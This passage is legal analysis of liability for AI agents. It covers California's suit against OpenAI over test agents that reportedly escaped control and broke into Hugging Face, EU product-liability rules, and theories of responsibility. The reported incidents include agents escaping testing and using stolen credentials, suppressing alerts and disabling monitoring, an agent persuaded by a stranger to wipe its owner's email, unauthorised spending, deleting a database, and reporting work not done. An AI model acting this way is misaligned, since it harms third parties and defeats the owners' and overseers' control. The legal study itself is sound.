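Other states had acted sooner. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general announced that his office had joined a coalition of 15 states, which did not include California (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The coalition's letter told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, the letter also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until the company could show that such testing was safe. The letter was not binding, but in any later case OpenAI cannot claim that it was unaware of the danger after August, and a court could penalize the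 company for destroying relevant documents.

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies.

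OpenAI's published chronology supports much of the allegation about warning signs. The event most similar to the attack came in May, when agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials, as they did again two months later. OpenAI also resumed its tests within days of discovering the takeover of an internal service in early July. The state's evidence of notice looks strong if OpenAI's managers knew about these events, or if a properly run company would have told them.

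According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, describes "earlier cases" involving the software repository RubyGems, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks *since* the one on Hugging Face. An incident that happened in June but came to light in September cannot prove what OpenAI knew in July. At most it shows that OpenAI would have learned of it sooner with better monitoring. The state therefore needs to establish when each incident occurred and when OpenAI learned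 of it.

The first of Bonta's two main legal grounds, which Vinyas (2026) sets out in detail in *Vinyas's Shortform*, is public nuisance. California's definition includes obstructing the free use of property in a way that affects a considerable number of people. The state argues that the break-ins did this and that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a device connected to the internet. A break-in at one company would fit the definition poorly, so the number of other victims matters. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents had entered their systems, and that some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Knowledge of the danger can also matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers.

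The second ground is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that the nuisance is unlawful and that it is unfair to develop very capable models without safeguards that match the risk. The unfairness argument is close to the reasoning behind the Hand formula. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. California only has to prove that the statements were likely to deceive, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead. OpenAI can answer that promises of "appropriate safeguards" are too vague to be false, but a specific promise of constant monitoring would be harder to defend. The state also treats the agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation as fraud by the company, a much less familiar theory.

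According to Vinyas, most of the other state cases against OpenAI mainly use the agent incidents to show that the company deceived ChatGPT's customers, while California's suit treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims.

California wants the court to prohibit the practices and order OpenAI to abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, legal fees, and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The deception claim could cost far more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants, a total the trial court had reached by counting individual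 misleading communications. Penalties go to the government, and the suit does not seek damages for Hugging Face's costs.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone, Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehavior by its agents. Pusateri also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No judge has ruled on the dispute.

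OpenAI may also argue that its improvements have left no nuisance to abate. The state can respond with OpenAI's own later research. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October finding that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The latest reported development is a November 22 newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no news outlet appeared to have reported a ruling, a hearing or a formal answer from OpenAI.

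### Do safety reports punish the companies that write them?

Bonta's use of those research findings illustrates the concern that liability discourages testing, because a company that never looks for problems has no reports to hand over.

The mailbox example shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose the developer doesn't yet know that the risk is 1 in 5,000, and a yearly test that would reveal it costs $100,000. Testing and then adding the confirmation step would cost $300,000 a year. Doing neither costs the developer nothing unless victims sue and win. If losses total $1 million a year, the developer saves money by staying ignorant as long as it expects to pay for less than 30% of them, leaving aside legal fees and lost customers. Many victims would never find out what happened or would lack the evidence to sue, so recovering even 30% of the losses would be hard.

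Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem. The problem is especially serious for advanced AI, because the public depends on developers themselves to discover new dangers. OpenAI's behavior since July is mixed evidence. It kept publishing unflattering research while states were threatening to sue, but if Bonta is right, it was much less open when he asked for details.

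Claimants sometimes rely on published research to prove more than it can. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of law after ChatGPT allegedly told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. Stanford Law School argues that the failure was foreseeable because OpenAI had published research on why language models state falsehoods confidently. It adds that developers who cannot explain their models' outputs cannot call the failures unpredictable. But knowing that a model will sometimes be wrong is very different from knowing that it will lead a particular kind of user into a harmful lawsuit. The Georgia judge in *Walters* declined to treat releasing an imperfect model as negligent in itself. If courts require claimants to show that the earlier failures were similar to their own case, publishing general research will add little to a developer's liability.

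The rule against using later repairs to prove fault gives companies some protection, but it has large gaps. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). California generally cannot use those changes to prove OpenAI was careless in July. But the rule covers only repairs made after the harm in dispute, so someone whom an agent harmed in September could use the August changes. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule does not cover the investigation that led to a repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), for example, it did not cover a manufacturer's report on a burned logging machine.

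Legislators can go further by creating a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies that meet certain conditions. A 2005 federal statute lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to patient-safety organizations without having to produce them in malpractice suits, while the patient's ordinary medical records remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of why an agent deleted a mailbox but still give the publisher access to the logs. If the rule also covered the logs, many victims would be unable to prove their claims.

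Companies can already get a cruder form of this protection by having lawyers direct their tests. Workday's bias-testing data is privileged for now, so neither the job applicants nor other companies that might have learned from it can see it. Workday did not have to fix anything to get that protection.

Compulsory testing prevents developers from choosing to stay ignorant. If every developer has to test for wrongful deletions, the careful ones are no longer at a disadvantage. Ramakrishnan favors rules that have government bodies or neutral outside experts ensure that developers investigate their models' risks properly. A company that tests only because it must may still choose easy tests, so the outside experts matter as much as the obligation. Even without a statute, courts can treat failure to run an obvious test as careless in itself, which raises the share of losses that an ignorant developer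 should expect to pay.

### Industry custom and published frameworks

OpenAI's remark that every major lab faces the same challenge is partly an appeal to custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

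Anthropic's intrusions show that OpenAI was not alone, but Anthropic believes that properly isolating its tests would have prevented them. If so, the industry knew of a precaution and failed to apply it properly. Industry custom would help OpenAI more if it could show that its rivals' agents had escaped from tests isolated as well as anyone knew how. Professional custom largely sets the standard of care for doctors in many states, but AI developers have no comparable system of training and licensing to justify the same deference.

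Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they intend to use. In a negligence case, a company's own policy is usually evidence of reasonable care, but not the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle and pointed to the store's manual on spills. Indiana's highest court held that the trial court should not have told the jury to treat the manual as the measure of ordinary care. Otherwise, companies that set stricter rules than the law requires would be worse off than companies with no manual.

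A framework can still increase the legal risk for a developer that ignores it. If the mailbox agent's developer had promised to test every deletion tool before release and then skipped the test, the publisher could use the promise to show that the developer understood the risk and considered the test feasible. Deception claims are a greater risk because breaking a published promise may itself be the violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

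## Who is liable when no person intended the harmful act?

A company can be liable for negligence, public nuisance or misleading advertising without meaning to hurt anyone, but fraud and most serious crimes require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false or intending to enter someone else's computer. An AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognizes. If neither its user nor its developer foresaw what it would do, there may be no one who meets the legal definition of the fraud or crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) traces the usual name for this problem, the "responsibility gap", to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

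The gap matters more now that the White House is relying on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). Legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for this approach (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

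### Why the hacking statute probably does not apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Some of its provisions cover reckless or accidental damage, but the access must be intentional. "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone," as the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* puts it. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The statute lets victims sue for damages, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

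Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses a comparison with Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled part of the early internet in 1988. Morris was convicted even though he had not meant to do any damage. But he had intended his program to enter other people's computers, and OpenAI's staff apparently had no such intention.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon block them. The court lifted an order against Perplexity, reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on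 AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports.

The ruling may not extend to agents that choose their own targets. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court as stressing that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". No user chose Hugging Face as the target in OpenAI's test, whereas a Comet user chooses to shop on Amazon. Even if a court decided that whoever started the test had "accessed" Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors would still have to prove that this person intended to. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden.

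Repeated failures could make intent easier to establish in tort law, which treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), Washington's highest court held that a five-year-old who moved a chair could be liable for battery if he knew that a woman was about to sit on it. But courts usually require near-certainty about a particular victim or a small group, so a developer's knowledge that its agents will break in somewhere, at some point, would usually not be enough. Without that limit, every carmaker would be treated as intending the deaths it can predict from accident statistics.

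### Weil's warning and Ohm's answer

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors liability without proof of fault, warns in Stanciuc's article that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Krook describes an English case that illustrates this gap. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. It replied "I'm impressed" and later assured him that he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook thinks a person who had encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but a chatbot cannot be. Treating the developer as an accessory is also hard because, as Just Security points out, making a product with so many lawful uses is poor evidence of wanting a crime.

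Krook expects the problem to grow as AI agents hire people online for physical errands. A courier who unknowingly delivers stolen goods is normally innocent, and whoever used the courier is legally responsible. If an agent planned the delivery while pursuing a lawful instruction, there may be no guilty person behind the courier.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old liability principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven similarly argues that tort law needs targeted refinements to handle AI agents rather than an overhaul, according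 to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

Courts have long dealt with dangerous things that have no intentions, such as animals. A security executive quoted by Tucker compares a developer to a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. American tort law is stricter, because the owner of an escaped tiger is generally liable even if the cage was locked. The comparison therefore supports strict liability better than it supports a duty to take care.

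Weil's warning is largely right about criminal law and about frauds that cost victims only money, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the dishonest AI sales agent. Negligence law rarely covers such losses, and a fraud claim requires a person who knew of the lie. Ohm seems to accept that there is a gap, since he told the senators that intent requirements could limit hacking law and urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. But Weil's warning is too broad if it covers every kind of claim. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and California's nuisance claim does not require proof that anyone intended the attack.

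### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, including deployers. The law is mostly preventive, because the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's defense of its chatbot, which a Canadian tribunal rejected.

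Business groups feared that courts would read California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill, and the final text preserves every other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

These exceptions leave defendants several arguments. In the disabled-email case from the red-team study, a tester, Natalie Shapira, persuaded an agent called Ash to wipe the email setup of its owner, Chris Wendler. Under AB 316, the software's developers could not argue that Ash did it on its own. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a drastic step, that Wendler gave Ash too much access, or that Shapira caused the loss. The first of these is close to the barred argument, and courts will have to decide when unpredictability is evidence that the harm was unforeseeable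 and when it is only another way of saying that the agent acted on its own.

The law also doesn't help a claimant prove intent. It removes a defense but creates no new claim, so someone suing for fraud must still show that a person knew about the lie.

### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is vicariously liable for torts an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer had forbidden the act. An English judge set the classic limit in *Joel v. Morison* (1834), holding that a master is not liable when the servant is "on a frolic of his own". A delivery driver is still on the job when stopping for coffee, but not when driving to another city to see a friend.

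Many American courts decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's act by asking whether the employee meant, at least partly, to serve the employer. That question makes little sense for software, but courts can also ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the employer's activity. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor returning drunk from shore leave turned some valves and flooded the drydock that held his ship. He was serving nobody's purpose, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage of this kind was a characteristic risk of its activity.

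Wendler lost only time, but suppose Ash's reset had also destroyed a client's only copy of some files. Giving in to a pushy stranger is a characteristic risk of an agent that answers messages, so under the *Bushey* test Wendler would be liable to the client if a court found that Ash had committed a wrong. The court could judge Ash as if it had legal duties, which LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls the "fictive" approach. This requires no new legal status for AI, though the article favors giving agents actual duties in some cases.

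Comparing the agent to an employee does not help Wendler recover his own loss, because he would be the employer. The limit on employers' liability also works badly for software. An employer is not liable when an employee goes on a frolic, but the victim can still sue the employee. If an agent does something far outside its task, excusing the company that used it leaves the victim with no one to sue, unless the developer is liable on some other ground.

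### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that liability for an AI program's conduct should not depend on the program's state of mind. The law would instead hold the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible for meeting those standards. Ayres and Balkin argue that a business should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

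Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue over false statements, partly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people. They argue that a program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true of the program, but a developer who fears lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all.

In the email case, a careful human assistant would not have dismantled the boss's email at a stranger's insistence. Ash's conduct therefore fell below the standard, which establishes the wrong that is missing when Ash is compared to an employee. If a court applies the proposal by comparing Ash's act with a careful person's, the company responsible is liable even if its own testing was flawless, which is close to strict liability. If the court instead asks whether the company took reasonable steps to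 reduce the risk, the result is mostly ordinary negligence. The proposal would change more for fraud and other wrongs that now require intent.

It also leaves open who is responsible, so a court would still have to divide fault among Wendler, OpenClaw's developers, and Moonshot, which trained the underlying model.

### Looking at who planned what

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes three types of interaction between a person and an AI agent. In "pure tool use", a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product liability applies. In "collaborative planning", one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues something nobody asked for.

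One of Yao's examples of collaborative planning is an agent that Sebastian Heyneman asked to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client chooses the result but not the methods, and is usually not liable for how the contractor works. Responsibility would then fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step. When an agent gives advice and a person follows it, as when lawyers file a brief with invented cases, fault depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the person checked.

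For autonomous drift, Yao borrows from employment law the idea of a frolic, in which an employee abandons assigned work for their own purposes. The user is no longer responsible, and the developer is liable for a defective design because the agent could abandon its task without checking with anyone. This gives the victim someone to sue, which a pure employee comparison would not. But Yao calls this liability strict, whereas American courts often require proof that a safer design was feasible.

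To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's log. In the email case, the answers depend on whose instructions count:

| Question | Judged by Wendler's instructions | Judged by Shapira's request |
|---|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to assist him | Yes, to delete a secret |
| Was the reset an ordinary means to that goal? | No | Arguably, as Ash had no tool for deleting one email |
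| Was it within the agent's permissions? | Technically, because Ash had unrestricted use of the command line | She had no authority to grant any |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it never asked him | No, she confirmed it |
| Likely type of interaction | Autonomous drift | Collaborative planning |

The developer is liable under the first column. Under the second, much of the blame goes to Shapira, who knowingly approved the method. The first column seems right because Wendler, not Shapira, owned the agent. But Yao designed the questions for one user and one agent, so they will often be hard to apply to agents that take messages from many people.

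Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to build in four safeguards:

- confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties
- visible sources and warnings of uncertainty when the agent gives advice
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident logs of what it did and who approved it

Judges and juries can check whether a product has these features without understanding how the model works. If the logs are missing or selective, a court could assume the worst about the party that controlled them, which would help victims whose cases now fail for lack of evidence. The confirmation rule should require the owner to confirm, preferably through a channel that outsiders can't use, because Ash asked the wrong person.

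Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to clicking through confirmations. The framework also cannot make a bankrupt defendant pay.

### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical answer is to let victims sue the AI system itself. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways to make an AI system a legal person. The first is fictional personhood, like that of a corporation, which the law creates and can abolish. The second is a legal identity like that of a human being, whom the law recognizes as already existing and entitled to basic rights. They believe the law may be able to handle today's liability disputes while treating AI as an object, but expect this to become harder as systems grow more autonomous.

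A legal identity would mainly protect the AI system. Fictional personhood is a more plausible way to compensate victims, if each agent holds money or insurance. If Ash had neither, it could not pay a judgment won by Wendler's client, and the companies behind Ash could say that the client had sued the right defendant. Michael Duffy warns, in an article quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, that those who profit from AI could "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation".

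In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the owner of a taxi fleet had split it among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that an injured pedestrian could not reach the owner's personal wealth merely because the company that owned the cab had so little. If AI agents were legal persons, a developer could do the same with thousands of them. The law could require enough insurance for each agent, but it could just as easily require the developer or deployer to carry that insurance, without making the agent a person.

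It would also be hard to say which agent owes the money. In another test, an impostor got Ash to wipe its own memory files. Ash's owner could have switched it to a different model or made ten copies of it, and it is unclear which of the resulting agents would inherit Ash's debts.

### Outsiders who trick an agent

Shapira was a researcher working with Wendler, but a malicious stranger could have sent Ash the same messages. The stranger would be the obvious first defendant, but might not have broken the rule against unauthorized access, because hacking usually means getting past a security barrier, as a speaker explains in Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, and the stranger would only have messaged an agent on an open channel. Another part of the hacking statute may fit better, because it covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer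 without authorization.

In practice, the stranger may have used an anonymous account that nobody can trace. The client would then sue Wendler or the developers, who would argue that the stranger's wrong was a "superseding cause", meaning a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railroad spilled gasoline and a man set it alight with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had started the fire carelessly, but not if he had done so on purpose.

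Modern courts are more willing than earlier ones to hold a careless party liable for harm that involves someone else's later wrong. They generally ask whether the later wrong was foreseeable, and that wrong usually does not excuse the defendant if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot avoid liability by blaming the thief, because the lock was there to keep thieves out.

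When a weakness is well known, a deployer will find it much harder to blame the person who tricked its agent. Since February 2026, at the latest, deployers have been able to read that agents may obey insistent strangers. A deployer that still lets strangers message an agent that can delete clients' files can hardly call the trick unforeseeable. Ordinary hacking cases support this view. In 2017 hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that had had a patch available for about two months. A federal court later allowed consumers' negligence claims to proceed.

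No patch fully stops an agent from obeying the wrong person, so reasonable care mainly means limiting the damage it can do. Wendler would have a good defense if he had required his own approval for every deletion and an attacker had defeated that safeguard by a method nobody had described before. OpenClaw's developers can argue that Wendler's team went against their security guidance by letting many people talk to the agent. That argument is probably stronger than blaming the stranger, although the client never saw the guidance.

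Even if the trickster's wrongdoing doesn't fully excuse the deployer, it may reduce what the deployer pays. Suppose the client loses $1 million, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the trickster and 30% on Wendler. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the client collects $300,000 from Wendler. Florida's highest court did not allow such a reduction in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a customer in a Walmart parking lot. It held that businesses that had carelessly failed to prevent the attack could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman. Under that rule, Wendler would owe the full $1 million.

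## What does the new European product liability law change?

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody was at fault, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use only over the internet. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the EU market from that day on, a start date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected by one day.

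### Who can sue, and whom

Only human beings have a right to compensation under the directive. The publisher in the mailbox example has no such right because it is a company. However, an insurer that has paid a person for a loss can take over that person's claim.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product, has it developed or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that puts its brand on another firm's AI agent is therefore liable for it. If a defective component such as the underlying language model caused the harm, the victim can also sue the component's maker. For products from outside the EU, the victim can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. But a developer that sells directly from American servers may have neither, in which case the victim has to pursue the developer abroad.

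A business that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. She is liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules, not the new ones. If she builds her own agent, she is a manufacturer, because the term includes someone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also covers products that a business first uses in the EU without selling them. An unreleased model under test could therefore qualify if a court accepted that an internal test counts as commercial use. Such a model could hardly qualify under American product liability law. Hugging Face would still have no claim under the directive, because it is a company.

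When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability). The manufacturer owes no less when a stranger contributed to the damage by exploiting a security flaw. Florida has a similar rule for businesses that carelessly let a gunman attack their customers. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. Contracts cannot limit what the manufacturer owes a victim, and member states cannot cap it.

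### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design, although American courts often require one. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including when they are not concentrating, and what its intended users need.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. The mailbox agent's developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had programmed the agent to delete the scans. Nor could it rely on a warning, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

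Poor cybersecurity can be a defect too. If a stranger could persuade an agent to wipe its owner's private files, as a tester persuaded Ash to reset its owner's email, the owner could argue that the public is entitled to expect better security. An improved version released later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

For products that people expect to be extremely safe, such as medical implants, a court can find a unit defective because others from the same series were. All copies of an AI model share the same settings, so this reasoning could mean that later victims don't have to prove the same defect again. But a court would first have to decide that the public expects AI agents to be comparably safe.

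### Which damage the directive covers

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It therefore covers damage to a laptop used both at home and at work, but not the loss of a file used for both.

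Victims can recover all material losses resulting from such damage, including lost income. National law determines whether they also receive compensation for pain and suffering. Januschewsky notes that the new European law removes a €500 deduction for property damage.

Under the directive, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. It therefore does not cover much of the harm that AI agents have caused so far. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not help them.

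### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

American claimants can usually demand more evidence from companies, but for some European countries the new disclosure requirement is a large change. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government accepts that the requirement goes beyond its current rules. The law firm also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so European companies may find it harder to keep safety tests secret by having those lawyers handle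 them.

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but in five situations the court presumes one or more of these:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
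| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The second may be of little use against AI developers for now, because it depends on safety rules being in force, and EU legislators have delayed a core part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Once a legal duty to keep logs applies, courts will also presume that a product is defective if it cannot record its own operation.

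The last presumption is aimed at technology like AI. Courts are to consider whether the product uses machine learning and whether the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but need not prove that difficulty, and must still show that the defect or the causal link is "likely". This is a real concession in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, but it would mean much less in the United States, where "more likely than not" is already enough.

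Incident records could matter most for the fourth presumption, because courts are to decide what damage is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. A claimant would benefit considerably from a collection of investigated deletions all traced to a missing undo function, but not from a database entry that only repeats an allegation.

### Risks that science could not detect

Under the development-risk defense, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot avoid liability by proving that its own staff had not read the research.

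Suppose a developer releases an agent in January 2027. In March, researchers report that a common instruction makes such agents erase whole folders, and in June the agent erases somebody's family archive. The defect may have been undiscoverable in January. But the directive also refers to the period during which the product was in the manufacturer's control, and a developer that runs the agent on its own servers still controls it in June. If June is the relevant date, the developer cannot use the defense that the defect was undiscoverable. The article joins the two dates with "or", so courts will have to decide which one applies. The later date fits better with the manufacturer's continuing responsibility for its software.

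The EU's top court held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the old directive, that knowledge counts against the defense only if it was accessible. A failure recorded only in a competitor's private logs would probably not count. Each published incident report therefore narrows the defense for the whole industry, and companies that keep failures secret help preserve it.

An English court went further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Suppliers knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but had no way to tell which bags were infected. The court held that the defense does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in an individual product. Courts in the EU do not have to follow that ruling. If they do follow it, a developer who knows that agents sometimes obey strangers could not use the defense by arguing that no test predicts when this will happen.

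By December 2026, researchers and companies had published accounts of agents deleting files, reporting work they had not done and joining attacks in groups. A developer releasing a new agent now could hardly argue that any of these failures was undiscoverable. The defense should still apply to a new kind of failure, because a developer who knows only that AI can go wrong does not know what to look for.

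Member states can also restrict the defense. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Finland has long excluded it and plans to continue, while nine other countries are keeping the defense. A country may abolish it for a specific category of products, which could include AI agents, if it shows this is proportionate and in the public interest.

### Updates and open-source software

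Manufacturers are usually not liable for defects that arise after they put a product on the market. The directive removes this defense for software that the manufacturer can still update. If an update deletes the agent's undo function, or the developer fails to supply an update needed for safety, the developer is liable for the resulting damage. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for damage that results from an owner's failure to install one.

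Products already on the market on 9 December stay under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later modification or update may bring them under the new one if it is substantial. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A bug fix would not qualify, but replacing a chatbot's underlying model might.

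Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, although the volunteers who wrote it are not. Someone who sells an agent built on OpenClaw would therefore be liable for defects in OpenClaw. Charging nothing does not guarantee the exemption. Januschewsky thinks, with some hesitation, that the exemption would not cover a free tool on a company's website, and it probably would not cover a model that a company gives away to win customers.

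### Three losses under the new rules

The directive would not cover the loss of the database that Replit's agent deleted, because its owner, Jason Lemkin, used the data for work, even though he is an individual. He also restored the database for free, and data that the victim can recover for free usually involves no material loss. The publisher's scans fall outside the directive because they too were used for work, and also because the publisher is a company. Lemkin and the publisher would each need a claim in contract or under national negligence law.

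The EU excluded professional data partly to avoid too many lawsuits. The exclusion is reasonable where a business can negotiate with its supplier, but the publisher had no contract with the agent's developer. Because companies use agents mostly on work files, the exclusion will affect many victims.

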